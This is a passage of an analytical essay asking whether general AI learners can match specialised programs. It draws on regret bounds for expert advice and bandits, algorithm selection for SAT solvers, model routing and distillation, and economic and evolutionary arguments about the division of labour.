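Developers of general models avoid most of this computation because they don't try programs one by one. They use each error in training to work out which way to shift the model's adjustable numbers. If a lock opens only when all 100 of its switches are right, a burglar may have to try 2^100 combinations. But if each switch clicks when it is in the right position, 100 tests are enough. Training a neural network is much closer to the second case than to blind search, though it is harder because the numbers affect each other and the result may not be the best possible.

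After training, a general model brings a great deal of knowledge to each new task. Hutter foresaw something like this when he noted that his agent needs no built-in knowledge, because people can supply it as data in the first few steps. But he said it would be "cheating" to claim that the agent has no specialised algorithms if people supply them this way. The same applies to a language model that has learned statistics and organic chemistry from textbooks. It can do many kinds of task, but much of what it uses is specialised knowledge that people discovered. Its success therefore shows that a general learner doesn't have to approach a new task without prior knowledge, which is consistent with Szabo's claim that learning without it is hopelessly slow.

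The no-free-lunch theorems still apply to a trained model. Wolpert points out that using past problems to learn which algorithms work in the real world is itself a learning problem, so the theorems apply to it too. Someone who uses a trained model has to assume that new tasks will resemble earlier ones in some way, an assumption human experts also rely on.

In the example of the 100-bit program, the general model's disadvantage depends on how many bits each competitor still has to find. Suppose a specialist starts with 85 correct bits and a general model starts with 80. If both have to search blindly for the rest, the general model has 32 times as many candidates to test, which is feasible for a company with enough computers. If the general model starts with only 35, it has about 10^15 times as many, which is too many for any budget. The exponential growth that Szabo describes is real, but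 it depends on the difference in how many bits the two start with, and generality itself adds nothing to it.

The gap is probably small where experts have published their methods and large where they haven't. On an unsolved problem, the specialist also has many bits to find. A general model could start with more of them than the specialist if the missing idea comes from a subject they never studied.

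## How hard is it to choose among specialists and learn across tasks?

A general learner that knows little about a subject can still use a program with that knowledge built in, if it can pick the right one. Szabo, writing as nickLW, thought this would not help much, because skill at choosing algorithms is itself a specialty. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied such choices for decades. The difficulty depends largely on what the learner can see before and after it chooses.

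### Taking a weighted vote

Suppose three programs forecast the chance of rain each day, and a learner that knows nothing about weather wants to do nearly as well as the best of them. It can use a method called prediction with expert advice, where the "experts" can be programs:

1. Give each program a weight of 1.
2. Forecast the average of the programs' answers, counting each in proportion to its weight.
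3. After seeing whether it rains, score each program's error from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). This score is the program's loss.
4. Multiply each program's weight by e^(−η × loss), then return to step 2. The number η sets how quickly weights fall.

Suppose η is set so that a loss of 1 halves a program's weight. The programs put the chance of rain at 90%, 60% and 10%, and it rains. Their losses are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so their new weights are about 0.93, 0.76 and 0.54. If they forecast 80%, 50% and 20% for the next day, the learner forecasts 55%, whereas a plain average would give 50%.

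The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single program, which nobody can identify until the end. For N specialists and T rounds, *MetaCURL* (2024) gives the standard limit:

regret ≤ √((T/2) × ln N).

If the answers can't be averaged, as with chess moves, the learner can follow one specialist chosen at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The limit then applies to the learner's expected regret.

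The proof follows the total weight, which starts at N. Whenever the learner does badly, specialists with much of the weight have also done badly, so the total shrinks. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best specialist. If L is the learner's total loss and L* the best specialist's, then

e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and setting η to √(8 ln N / T) minimises the right-hand side.

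Szabo imagined quadrillions of specialised algorithms. With N = 10^15 specialists and T = 10,000 rounds, ln N is about 34.5 and the regret is at most about 416, or 0.04 a round. Squaring the number of specialists to 10^30 raises the limit only to 588. These limits are very small for a method that uses no knowledge of the subject, and Orabona (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*, proved that no method can guarantee much lower regret when N and T are both large.

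However, the learner is only competing with the best single specialist, and no single specialist is good at everything. A commenter on the forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggested combining specialists by weighted voting. Another replied that the real difficulty was combining specialists from different areas, such as a program for social skills and one for predicting the stock market.

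Suppose the 10,000 rounds cover 1,000 subjects, and we compare the learner with someone who picks the best specialist for each subject. There are N^1,000 ways to assign specialists to subjects, so the logarithm in the formula is 1,000 times as large. The limit on regret becomes about 13,100, which is more than the learner could lose in 10,000 rounds, so it guarantees nothing. Bringing the limit back to 4% a round would take ten million rounds, or 10,000 for each subject. Szabo's claim that skill at choosing doesn't carry over is correct for this learner, which starts again in every subject.

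### Trying one specialist at a time

Weighted voting also requires an answer from every specialist in every round. If each answer took a millionth of a second, a single computer would need about 32 years to collect 10^15 of them.

A learner that can use only one specialist per round faces a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines. It never finds out how the other specialists would have done, so it must sometimes try ones that look worse, in case they are better. One method, Exp3, still uses weights but picks a specialist at random and divides the loss it sees by the probability of that pick. A specialist with a 1% chance of selection therefore has its loss multiplied by 100 when it is picked, which makes the estimates right on average.

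Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove that the expected regret of Exp3 against a fixed sequence of losses is at most

√(2NT × ln N).

They also show that with N specialists and T rounds, no method can guarantee a shortfall of less than √(NT)/20 against the best specialist. The guaranteed shortfall therefore grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of specialists. With 100 specialists and 10,000 rounds, the upper limit is about 3,035, or 0.3 a round, compared with 152 for a learner that sees every answer.

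With 10^15 specialists, a learner can try at most one in every hundred billion in 10,000 rounds. Even by the lower limit, guaranteeing 4% a round would take more than 10^15 rounds. Choosing blindly is therefore hopeless in an economy like the one Szabo described.

Trying one specialist is more useful if it also shows how similar ones would have done. Suppose the 10^15 specialists fell into 100 groups, and one trial revealed the results of every specialist in the group. Regret over T trials would then grow roughly as √(100 × T), ignoring logarithmic factors.

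A learner also does better with a shortlist of specialists. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe Exp4, a method for a learner with K specialists and N rules for choosing among them, such as "use the third program if the problem has more than a million variables". Its regret over T rounds is at most about √(2KT × ln N). With ten specialists, 10^15 rules and a million rounds, that is 2.6% a round. A learner can therefore consider a vast number of rules, as long as something has already reduced the specialists to a few. To shorten the list, it needs a way to tell from a description of the problem which specialists are worth trying.

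### Choosing from the problem itself

The computer scientist John Rice set out this task in 1976 as the algorithm selection problem. His selector measures some features of a problem, such as its size, and uses them to predict which algorithm will do best. He called finding good features "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of the task. According to the survey *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012), Guo proved in 2003 that no procedure can make the best choice in every possible case. This limit applies to human experts too, and a selector can be useful without being perfect.

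Researchers have tested the idea most thoroughly on SAT solvers. These programs search for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Engineers use them to check circuits and software. One solver may quickly solve a formula that another fails to solve.

SATzilla is a well-known selector that chooses from a portfolio of solvers. It first runs one or two solvers briefly in case the formula is easy (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, *SATzilla*, 2011). If they fail, it measures features of the formula, uses a statistical model of each solver's past running times to predict how long each would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. SATzilla took two second places and a third in the 2003 SAT Competition, and won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze in 2007.

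This shows that a program can choose among specialists well enough to beat most of them. But Xu and colleagues write that an expert in the field generally has to supply the features, as Szabo would expect. Later competitions tested selectors in several fields. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) reports that choosing the best solver for each problem in the 2017 tests would have been 31.8 times as fast, on average, as always using the single best solver overall. The selectors achieved part of that gain, but none did well on every type of problem.

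*Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (Szeider, 2026) describes a newer selector that needs no features designed by experts. It shuffles the lines of the problem file, keeps the first 10,000 characters, and uses a general text model to turn them into a list of 3,072 numbers. It then finds the ten past problems with the most similar lists and picks the solver that did best on them, giving the most similar problems the most weight.

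Szeider tested this on 11 collections covering seven kinds of logical and mathematical problem, with the same settings throughout. The measure is how much of the gap between the single best solver and perfect choice a selector closes:

(single best − selector) / (single best − perfect choice).

Each term is an average running time, with a penalty for unsolved problems. In one collection these times were 1,015 for the single best solver, 570 for Szeider's selector and 440 for always choosing the fastest solver for each problem. Szeider's selector therefore closed 445/575, or 77%, of the gap, while a standard selector with expert features closed 40%. Szeider's did better in nine of the 11 collections, but on the main SAT collection it closed 68% of the gap, compared with 75% for the selector with expert features.

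This is good evidence against the strong form of Szabo's claim, since one method chose solvers well in seven fields without prior knowledge of any of them. But the method still needs specialised records of how every solver performed on earlier problems of the same kind, and it chose among at most 31 solvers. The seven fields are also much closer to each other than law is to radiology.

Language models may also be able to supply the features. In *Synthesizing Feature Extractors* (2026), an AI agent reads the definition of a family of problems and writes a program to measure the relevant features.

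### Writing a portfolio of specialists

A general model can also write the solvers. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write a SAT solver for each of 189 families of formulas, such as those from checking one kind of circuit. The model could test its solvers on 80% of the formulas in a family, and Green and colleagues kept the rest for the final comparison. On average, a solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce.

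Green and colleagues compared each new solver with whichever of four recent competition winners did best on its family of problems. The new solvers were better on 121 of the 189 families, and their average score was about five times as good, including the time needed to check the answers. They also combined more than a hundred earlier versions into one general-purpose solver, which won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

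They use Szabo's word, hyperspecialisation, and their results support his view that narrow programs are faster. But a general model wrote the narrow programs, as Wei Dai had predicted. It adapted known methods rather than inventing new ones. One solver, for example, recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves by simple counting that the rooks won't fit.

Of the specialist programs surveyed, 97% first check whether a formula has the expected structure and stop if it doesn't. This makes choosing much easier, because a system with a hundred such programs could give the formula to all of them and see which continue. A commenter on the forum post about general intelligence had similarly suggested that specialists should report greater uncertainty on questions outside their own area.

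One of the solvers did 10,000 times worse than the competition winner because the final comparison included a formula with its variables renamed and its parts reordered, and the agent had not seen a formula changed this way in that family. SAT is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check every answer and a bad solver wastes only time. A user with a different kind of problem might get a wrong answer and have no way to know.

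### Sending work to tools and models

Language models face Rice's problem whenever they decide which tool to use. The simplest method is to put a description of every tool in the model's instructions. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found that, with this method, the model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from 15 tools but only 78.2% from 640. It did better when a search program first made a shortlist.

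The best length for a shortlist of tools depends on the request. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time when the length varied and 87.1% when it always saw five tools. But the right tool has to be on the list, and in a library of 3,251 tools, a list of five included it only 64.7% of the time.

Descriptions can also mislead. *GRETEL* (2025) found that tools with suitable descriptions often don't work, so its system tries them out before choosing. *MagicSelector* (2026) uses one of the larger tests, with 44,000 tools, but Szabo's economy would have more than 20 billion times as many. Descriptions reduce the number of specialists to try, but the learner still needs some trial and error, and therefore some way to recognise a good result.

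Companies also use programs called routers to decide which language model should answer each question. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five sets of questions. The best methods were nearly equal in accuracy, and all of them were at least 10 percentage points below what a perfect choice of model for each question would have achieved. On one set the gap was 29 points. Training eight of the methods on about 300,000 questions, with larger text models, raised their accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

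Lu and colleagues think the routers mostly learn which models are good overall, and can't predict from a question which model will answer it correctly. They suggest giving a router part of each model's attempt. This would help for the same reason that seeing more answers helps in the theory of expert advice, but it would take more computation.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, found that it may be enough to use a much simpler method, assigning one model to each type of task, such as mathematics or coding. Lee gave 294 questions to 14 models, twice each, and counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times. The best single model answered 245 correctly. At least one other model correctly answered 29 of the questions it missed, and assigning models by task type recovered 21 of those. With the fixed table of assignments that Lee adopted, the models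 answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, compared with $7.69 for the best single model. Lee fitted and tested the table on the same questions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

The two studies suggest that coarse choices are easy but fine ones are hard. Coarse choices matter less among language models than among SAT solvers, because the models are all fairly general. The wrong model often still gives the right answer, whereas a solver written for rook problems is useless for almost anything else.

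### Stein's paradox

A general learner might also gain by learning many tasks together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider a famous result in statistics that seems to count against their case for specialised systems.

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate ten unknown numbers and has one measurement of each, with random errors of variance 1. The numbers may be unrelated. The obvious estimate of each number is its own measurement, which has an expected squared error of 1. The total expected squared error, called the risk, is 10.

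In the 1950s Charles Stein showed that with three or more numbers, another method always has a lower total risk. The version he developed with Willard James multiplies every measurement by

1 − (d − 2)/S,

where d is how many numbers there are and S is the sum of the squares of all the measurements. If S is 20, for instance, the statistician multiplies each of the ten measurements by 0.6. The total risk is

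d − (d − 2)² × E[1/S],

where E[1/S] is the expected value of 1/S. When all ten true values are zero, E[1/S] is 1/8, so the risk is 10 − 64/8 = 2, a fifth of what separate estimates achieve.

The method works because random errors tend to make the measurements too spread out, and pulling them towards zero corrects some of this. The method can also pull them towards any other value chosen in advance. If the true values are far from that value, S is large and the gain almost disappears. So although pooling never increases the total risk, it helps a lot only when someone has a good idea of where the true values lie.

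The gain is in total error, and a single estimate can get worse. Suppose nine of the true values are 0 and the tenth is 5. The total expected squared error falls from 10 to about 8, but the tenth number's share of it rises from 1 to about 2.7. A company that sells only the tenth estimate would do better to ignore the other nine. Specialists can therefore still compete in Szabo's market, even when one general method has the lowest total error.

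El-Mhamdi and colleagues also point out that Stein's result covers data but not computation. A method that learns from everything may need far more computing power than separate methods for each task. They note that scientists could in principle all study everything, but have organised themselves into specialised communities.

The second limit is poisoned training data, which they also raise as an objection to large models. Recommendation systems learn what one user likes partly from similar users, which works much better than learning from each user alone. But learning across users also lets people with fake accounts influence what everyone else sees, which they couldn't do if each user's recommendations depended only on that user's own choices.

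### Learning what tasks have in common

Much larger gains are possible when tasks share structure. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) studies a learner that meets many tasks from the same "environment", such as recognising different handwritten characters. Each character still looks much the same when the page is tilted slightly. A learner that discovers this from some characters doesn't have to discover it again for the rest.

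Baxter proves a limit on how much data such a learner needs when a neural network learns a shared set of features for n tasks. The number of examples for each task grows no faster than

a + b/n.

Here a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already knew the right features, and b measures how hard those features are to find. Suppose a is 50 and b is 10,000. Ignoring constant factors, a learner with one task needs 10,050 examples. A learner with 100 tasks needs 150 per task, or 15,000 in all, while 100 separate learners would need about a million.

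After enough tasks, the features are also likely to work for new tasks from the same environment. In an experiment that Baxter describes, a program used 400 Japanese characters to learn how to measure the similarity of two images. It then successfully used the same measure to learn 2,600 new characters.

Learning across tasks is the best theoretical reason to expect a general learner to catch up with specialists. In the medical records example, a general learner can learn from other diseases that one or two facts usually decide the outcome, and then it needs only a few patients to learn about a new disease. A specialist in one disease has to discover that pattern alone or get it from somebody else.

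Baxter's result is about the number of examples, and it puts no limit on the computation needed to find the features. It also holds only if the tasks are related. If a new task needs different features, the learner has to find them from that task alone, which in the example takes about 10,000 examples again.

The same applies to learning how to choose algorithms. A learner that has chosen programs for airline timetables may need little extra practice to choose them for railways, because the size of the network and the number of connections probably matter in both. That experience would help much less with choosing programs for X-rays.

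## Do the gains from specialising in markets and in nature carry over to software?

Much of Szabo's confidence in specialised machines came from economics. People who divide up their work produce far more than people who each do everything, and he thought the theory of computation proved the same about intelligence. But some of the reasons economists give for why people specialise depend on human limits. A person takes years to learn a trade, can practise it in only one place at a time, and eventually retires, whereas a developer can copy a trained model in minutes and the copies don't age.

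### Practice and the cost of learning a trade

In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith used a pin factory to show the gains from specialising. One untrained worker could hardly make twenty pins in a day, but ten workers who divided the job into about eighteen operations made more than 48,000, or 4,800 each. Smith gave three reasons: workers get quicker at a single operation with practice, they lose no time changing from one operation to another, and they are more likely to invent a machine for a job they do all day.

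A language model loses almost nothing by switching tasks. It can answer a question about tax and then one about poetry, and a developer who needs both answers at once can run two copies. Practice still matters, because models improve with training, but the developer can give every user the improved version instead of keeping one copy for tax and another for poetry.

In *Specialization and Human Capital*, Rosen (1983) emphasised that the investment needed to learn a skill doesn't depend on how much its owner uses it. Suppose law and medicine each take five years to learn, and two people each have forty years for study and work. They have sixty working years between them if both learn both subjects, and seventy if one learns only law and the other only medicine.

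A developer who trains a model in law and medicine pays for each subject once, and every copy then knows both. A copy that works only on law doesn't use its medical knowledge, but little is lost because nobody had to train that copy separately. The unused knowledge may still make the model larger and so more expensive to run. In the formula for average cost, T/n + r, the training cost T/n shrinks as n grows, which removes most of Rosen's reason for specialising, but some of it remains in the running cost r.

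Developers can reduce r by using only part of the network at a time, as in the 2017 translation model that Drexler cited. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word, though the rest still take up memory.

### How much work a specialist needs

Smith also explained why some people don't specialise. In his chapter *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, he describes a nailer who can make 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 in a working year. In the remote Highlands of Scotland, the nailer couldn't sell even 1,000 in a year. For the same reason, a country carpenter also makes furniture, wheels and ploughs. Specialised trades grew up first on coasts and rivers, where transport was cheap. Six or eight men with a ship could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as a hundred men with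 fifty waggons and four hundred horses.

Software is far cheaper to transport than nails. A program written in Edinburgh can reach customers all over the world the same day, so Smith's theory predicts that software will be highly specialised. This is a good argument for Szabo's view, but it applies only to jobs that enough customers need.

Suppose, using illustrative prices, that a specialist costs $200,000 to build and $0.001 per query to run, while a general model costs $0.01 per query and its developer has already paid for the training. The specialist saves $0.009 per query, so it is cheaper overall above about 22 million queries. A firm with a million queries a month would recover the $200,000 in a little under two years.

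That calculation assumes that prices stay the same. If the price of the general model halves every year and the specialist's running cost doesn't change, the firm saves less each year:

| Year | General model, per query | Specialist's saving over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01 | $108,000 |
| 2 | $0.005 | $48,000 |
| 3 | $0.0025 | $18,000 |
| 4 | $0.00125 | $3,000 |

By the fifth year the general model is cheaper to run, and the specialist has saved only $177,000, so it becomes obsolete before the firm can recover its $200,000. If the specialist's running cost also halves every year, the firm breaks even late in the fourth year.

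Real prices have fallen much faster than this. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. A firm that builds a specialist therefore risks being overtaken by rapidly improving general models, unless it can cheaply rebuild the specialist from each new one.

Accuracy can matter more than price. If each mistake costs the firm $1 and the specialist makes one fewer mistake per hundred queries, it saves the firm another cent per query. The break-even point then falls to about 10.5 million queries. In medicine or engineering, where a mistake can cost thousands of dollars, a slightly more accurate specialist might pay for itself almost at once.

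Discovery is different, because a theorem needs to be discovered only once. If a specialist costs $200,000 to build and the problem needs solving only once, no later queries share that cost, so a general model can be expensive to run and still be cheaper overall. But a specialist can be worth building when many discoveries answer the same kind of question. AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins.

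As in the insurance example, the general model's advantage shrinks if specialists become cheap to build. If a specialist costs $37 to build, the average for Green and colleagues' logic solvers, the break-even point falls to about 4,100 queries.

### Small models that learn from large ones

One cheap way to build a specialist is distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to help produce about 800,000 examples, mostly of step-by-step reasoning, and trained six smaller models on them. One of them did much better at competition mathematics than a same-sized model DeepSeek had trained by trial and error.

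Distillation can also save a lot of computation. In May 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team compared two ways of improving a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took almost 18,000 hours of processor time, while distillation from larger models took about 1,800 and gave better results.

Those small models could still do many kinds of task, so being small doesn't make a model specialised. In August 2025 Google released a model for narrower uses, Gemma 3 270M, which has only 270 million parameters and can be adapted by developers to one job, such as sorting customer messages. Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued the same year that most of the work AI agents give to language models is narrow and repetitive. They estimated that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. They estimated that small models could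 handle 40% to 70% of the requests in three existing agent systems, but they hadn't built versions of those systems to check.

This supports Szabo on common, repetitive work, where a narrow model can be much cheaper. However, distilled specialists get many of their abilities from a general model. Developers can use a better general model to train better specialists, so the two kinds of system don't simply compete.

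Distillation is less useful for discovery. A small model trained to imitate a larger one mostly learns what the larger one can already do. To go further, it needs something else to learn from, such as experiments or a program that checks its answers.

### The cost of working together

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1994) argue that specialisation makes people more productive, but that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits it before the size of the market does. Members of a larger team have more reason to shirk, more opportunity to demand a bigger share by holding up the work, and more colleagues they might misunderstand.

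They write the net output per member of a team of n specialists as

y = B(H, n) − C(n),

where B is the benefit of specialising, H is general knowledge, and C is the cost of coordination per member. Teams should grow until one more member would add as much to C as to B. For a simple example, let B be 10√n and C be n. The best team then has 25 members, each producing 50 − 25 = 25 units. If coordination costs halve, the best team has 100 members, each producing 100 − 50 = 50. A doubling of B, as knowledge grows, also raises the best team size to 100.

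Becker and Murphy use the model to explain why most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Doctors do specialise in diseases that take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat, such as childhood cancer. Specialisation has increased as medical knowledge has grown. Probably no more than 15% of doctors in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75% of American doctors by the late twentieth.

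Copies of one model that belong to the same company have little reason to shirk or exploit each other, and they can exchange long documents in seconds. By Becker and Murphy's reasoning, this easier coordination should lead to more specialisation, which again supports Szabo's argument.

But Becker and Murphy assume that workers start out identical and become different by each spending time on a few tasks. If software can copy what one worker has learned to all the others, they have less to gain from learning different things. Some division of labour would remain, because each copy can read only a limited amount at once. One copy might read a patient's history while another searches the medical literature. Both would have the same skills, so they could swap jobs the next day.

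Coordination is also still difficult when specialists have different training. Choosing the right program for an unfamiliar question is like choosing the right specialist for an unknown illness. A general model that can handle most of the question itself avoids some of this difficulty, much as a paediatrician does by treating most of a child's illnesses.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues review economic research showing that firms often do work in-house instead of buying it from a specialist when they lack information about suppliers or can't write down exactly what they want. Software tasks are often hard to specify in this way. A company can easily order a program that sorts numbers, but "write a good letter to an angry customer" is hard to put in a contract. Such work suits a general model that the company can correct when it gets something wrong.

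Human limits can also discourage specialisation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that people who repeat one small task all day become bored and less motivated, and that extreme division of labour in factories has damaged workers' health. They see no such problem for algorithms. A factory might let workers change jobs for their wellbeing, but that reason doesn't apply to software.

### The burden of knowledge

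Scientists also specialise because nobody has time to learn everything. Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything new. Innovators can study for longer or choose a narrower field, but those who choose a narrower field can do less alone and depend more on teamwork. In data on inventors, Jones found that age at first invention, specialisation and team size had all risen over time.

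People specialise partly because they have limited time to learn, and software escapes this constraint more completely than any other that leads people to specialise. Every new scientist starts school knowing no physics, while a developer can continue training an existing model. Even a model trained from scratch can take in more text in a few months than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Reading about a subject isn't the same as mastering it, and much of what laboratory scientists know is never published, but a general model doesn't have to give up chemistry to make time for biology.

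*Against the burden of knowledge* argues that Jones may overstate the burden even for people. New discoveries often replace old knowledge, leaving the next generation less to learn. Navigators with satellite positioning, for instance, don't need years of practice with a sextant. Where this happens, human experts are less handicapped, and a general model's enormous reading gives it less of an advantage.

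Anderson (2011) models a worker's choice between knowing one field in depth and having a wider range of problems to work on. When problems are easy, being a generalist makes sense. As problems get harder, depth becomes more valuable and workers specialise, even though society would be better off if some remained generalists.

That last result suggests a gap that a general AI model could fill. If markets produce too few people who know several fields, problems that require knowledge of two fields may go unsolved, including some that would be easy for anyone who knew both. These problems are better opportunities for a newcomer than ones that thousands of specialists have already worked on, but the economic model can't show how many of them exist.

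### Knowledge that stays where it is

Friedrich Hayek's argument is the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how long people take to learn. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that nobody can plan an economy well from the centre, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows which vessel is leaving half empty, an estate agent knows which owner may sell, and a manager knows which machine is idle this week.

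A planner can't solve this by collecting statistics, because statistics lump different things together. A table that lists 500 idle machines doesn't show that one of them is next to a factory that needs it today. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make the decision.

That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, and can get it from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and buyers all over the world use less of it or switch to something else. Hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. In Hayek's view, the price system achieves what a single mind with all the information might have achieved, without anyone needing to have it all.

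Training a larger model on more text does little to change this, because books don't record which ship is sailing half-empty this afternoon. Companies also have good reasons to keep their records private, especially from an AI developer that might sell the benefit to their competitors. Becker and Murphy add that local knowledge takes effort to acquire, and that people make the effort because they expect to profit from it.

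However, Hayek's argument is about where to make decisions, and it doesn't require the people or programs making them to have different skills. A company could run a copy of one general model in every port, each with access to that port's records. Like Hayek's shippers, the copies would be in different places and know different facts, but they would all have the same training. Szabo needs the stronger claim that each port would do better with its own learning method.

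The gains from specialising sometimes carry over to software. A port with twenty years of private records about tides, cranes and delays could train a program on them that no outsider could match. The port could also give a general model the relevant records along with each question, which takes no training. Which works better depends on whether the useful pattern is spread across millions of records or visible in a few.

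Hayek concedes that a group of well-chosen experts may be able to command the best scientific knowledge available, though he adds that someone still has to choose them. His argument is therefore strong for trade and logistics but weaker for mathematics, where most of what matters is already in print and the facts are the same everywhere. Experimental science falls in between, because laboratories have equipment, samples and failed experiments that outsiders don't know about.

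### Specialists and generalists in nature

Goldfeder and colleagues think biology and markets favour specialists for the same reason. An animal has limited resources, so getting better at one way of life often makes it worse at another. They cite Futuyma and Moreno's 1988 review of ecological specialisation, and a 2012 review by Forister and colleagues for the point that a generalist has traits suited to several environments but the ideal combination for none. Similarly, firms that perform badly go out of business, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect customers to abandon AI models that are too expensive or too inaccurate at the jobs that matter.

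There are many specialists in nature. By one common estimate, fewer than 10% of plant-eating insect species feed on more than three plant families. A specialist can evolve ways to deal with the particular poisons in its food plant, which may give it an advantage over an insect that eats whatever it finds.

But biologists have had trouble showing that trade-offs are the main cause of specialisation. If they were, insects whose genes make them good at eating one plant should usually be bad at eating others. Experiments often find no such pattern, and sometimes find that insects that do well on one plant also do well on another. Forister and colleagues concluded that more complicated explanations were replacing the theory of simple genetic trade-offs. They also reported that specialists have evolved into generalists, as well as the reverse.

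Another explanation, proposed by the entomologist Elizabeth Bernays, is that an insect with a tiny nervous system can find a good plant faster and more reliably if it pays attention to only one kind. In her experiments, generalist insects often took longer to decide and chose less well. This supports Szabo's view that having to choose is a disadvantage, but here the limit is the size of the insect's brain, and AI developers can build larger systems.

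Changing conditions can also favour generalists. Suppose a specialist insect's population doubles in years when its food plant grows well and falls to 40% of its previous size in other years, while a generalist's population grows by 10% every year. If good and bad years alternate, the specialist's population is multiplied by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 every two years, and the generalist's by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The specialist eventually dies out, even though it does far better than the generalist in good years.

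Ecologists have found that as people alter habitats, specialists have declined in many groups of animals and plants while generalists have spread. Specialised programs may be vulnerable to change in the same way. If a tax authority rewrites its forms, a program built for the old ones can't handle the new ones until somebody updates it, while a general model can read the new instructions.

The comparison with animals has the same weakness as Kelly's Swiss army knife analogy. An animal has to carry all its abilities in one body and can't borrow those of another species. Even where biological trade-offs are real, they may not apply to a model that can call other programs.

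### Why did humans spread?

In the LessWrong thread, Wei Dai asked Szabo why, if specialisation has such large advantages, specialised animals had not already occupied every niche that humans took over. Humans arrived late in a world full of excellent hunters, swimmers and climbers, roughly as the AGI in Szabo's argument would arrive in a world full of specialised algorithms.

Humans have done well as newcomers among specialised species. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that humans and their livestock make up about 96% of the total mass of mammals on Earth. Specialised wild mammals, from whales to bats, make up the other 4%.

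Szabo came closest to an answer when he claimed that people are themselves bundles of special-purpose techniques. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby developed a similar view in detail. They compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, with separate mechanisms for problems our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as finding food, choosing mates and detecting cheats.

Part of Cosmides and Tooby's argument is that a general learner couldn't discover some important things in one lifetime. For example, children of close relatives have a higher risk of genetic disease, but someone who had to learn this by trial and error would learn it too late. They concluded that evolution must have supplied an aversion to incest.

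Cosmides and Tooby also cited a puzzle in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, a person has to turn over the A and the 7, but usually no more than a quarter of people choose correctly. When the cards show what four people are drinking or how old they are, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18, about three-quarters choose correctly. Cosmides and Tooby took this as evidence for a special mechanism that detects people who break social rules. Critics reply that the second version simply makes it clearer which cards are relevant.

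The psychologists Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald replied in 2005 that evolution had also produced domain-general mechanisms, which work on many kinds of problem. They accept that people have specialised mechanisms for problems that stayed the same for many generations. But ancestral environments also changed, and no species can evolve a mechanism for a problem it has never met. General abilities such as working memory, analogy and learning from rewards help with new problems. The learner doesn't have to discover from nothing what counts as success, because it inherits motives such as hunger and fear.

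The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* goes further and proposes that the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms, starting from learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple innate circuits. Some of the best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, and the ferrets could use it to see.

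Other evidence suggests that the brain has more built-in structure. Nearly all healthy people process language in similar parts of the brain, and adults who suffer damage there often have lasting trouble speaking. Supporters of the universal learner view reply that brains with similar wiring develop the same arrangement, and that an adult would need years to relearn language. The ferret experiments show that brain tissue is flexible, but not that it could learn everything equally well.

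This dispute is less decisive for AI than it seems. Even if Cosmides and Tooby are right that the mind is mostly a set of specialised mechanisms, those mechanisms evolved mainly in Africa, so none was for hunting seals through holes in sea ice. People learned to do it anyway. A fixed set of mechanisms can't explain this unless people can combine them in new ways. Cosmides and Tooby later argued similarly that many specialised mechanisms working together give people "improvisational intelligence".

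Szabo's description of people may therefore be correct without explaining why they spread. The ability to make new techniques matters more than whether general or specialised mechanisms produce it. The ancestors of polar bears took a great many generations to evolve thick fur. A person can sew a fur coat in a few days, take it off indoors and teach a neighbour to make another.

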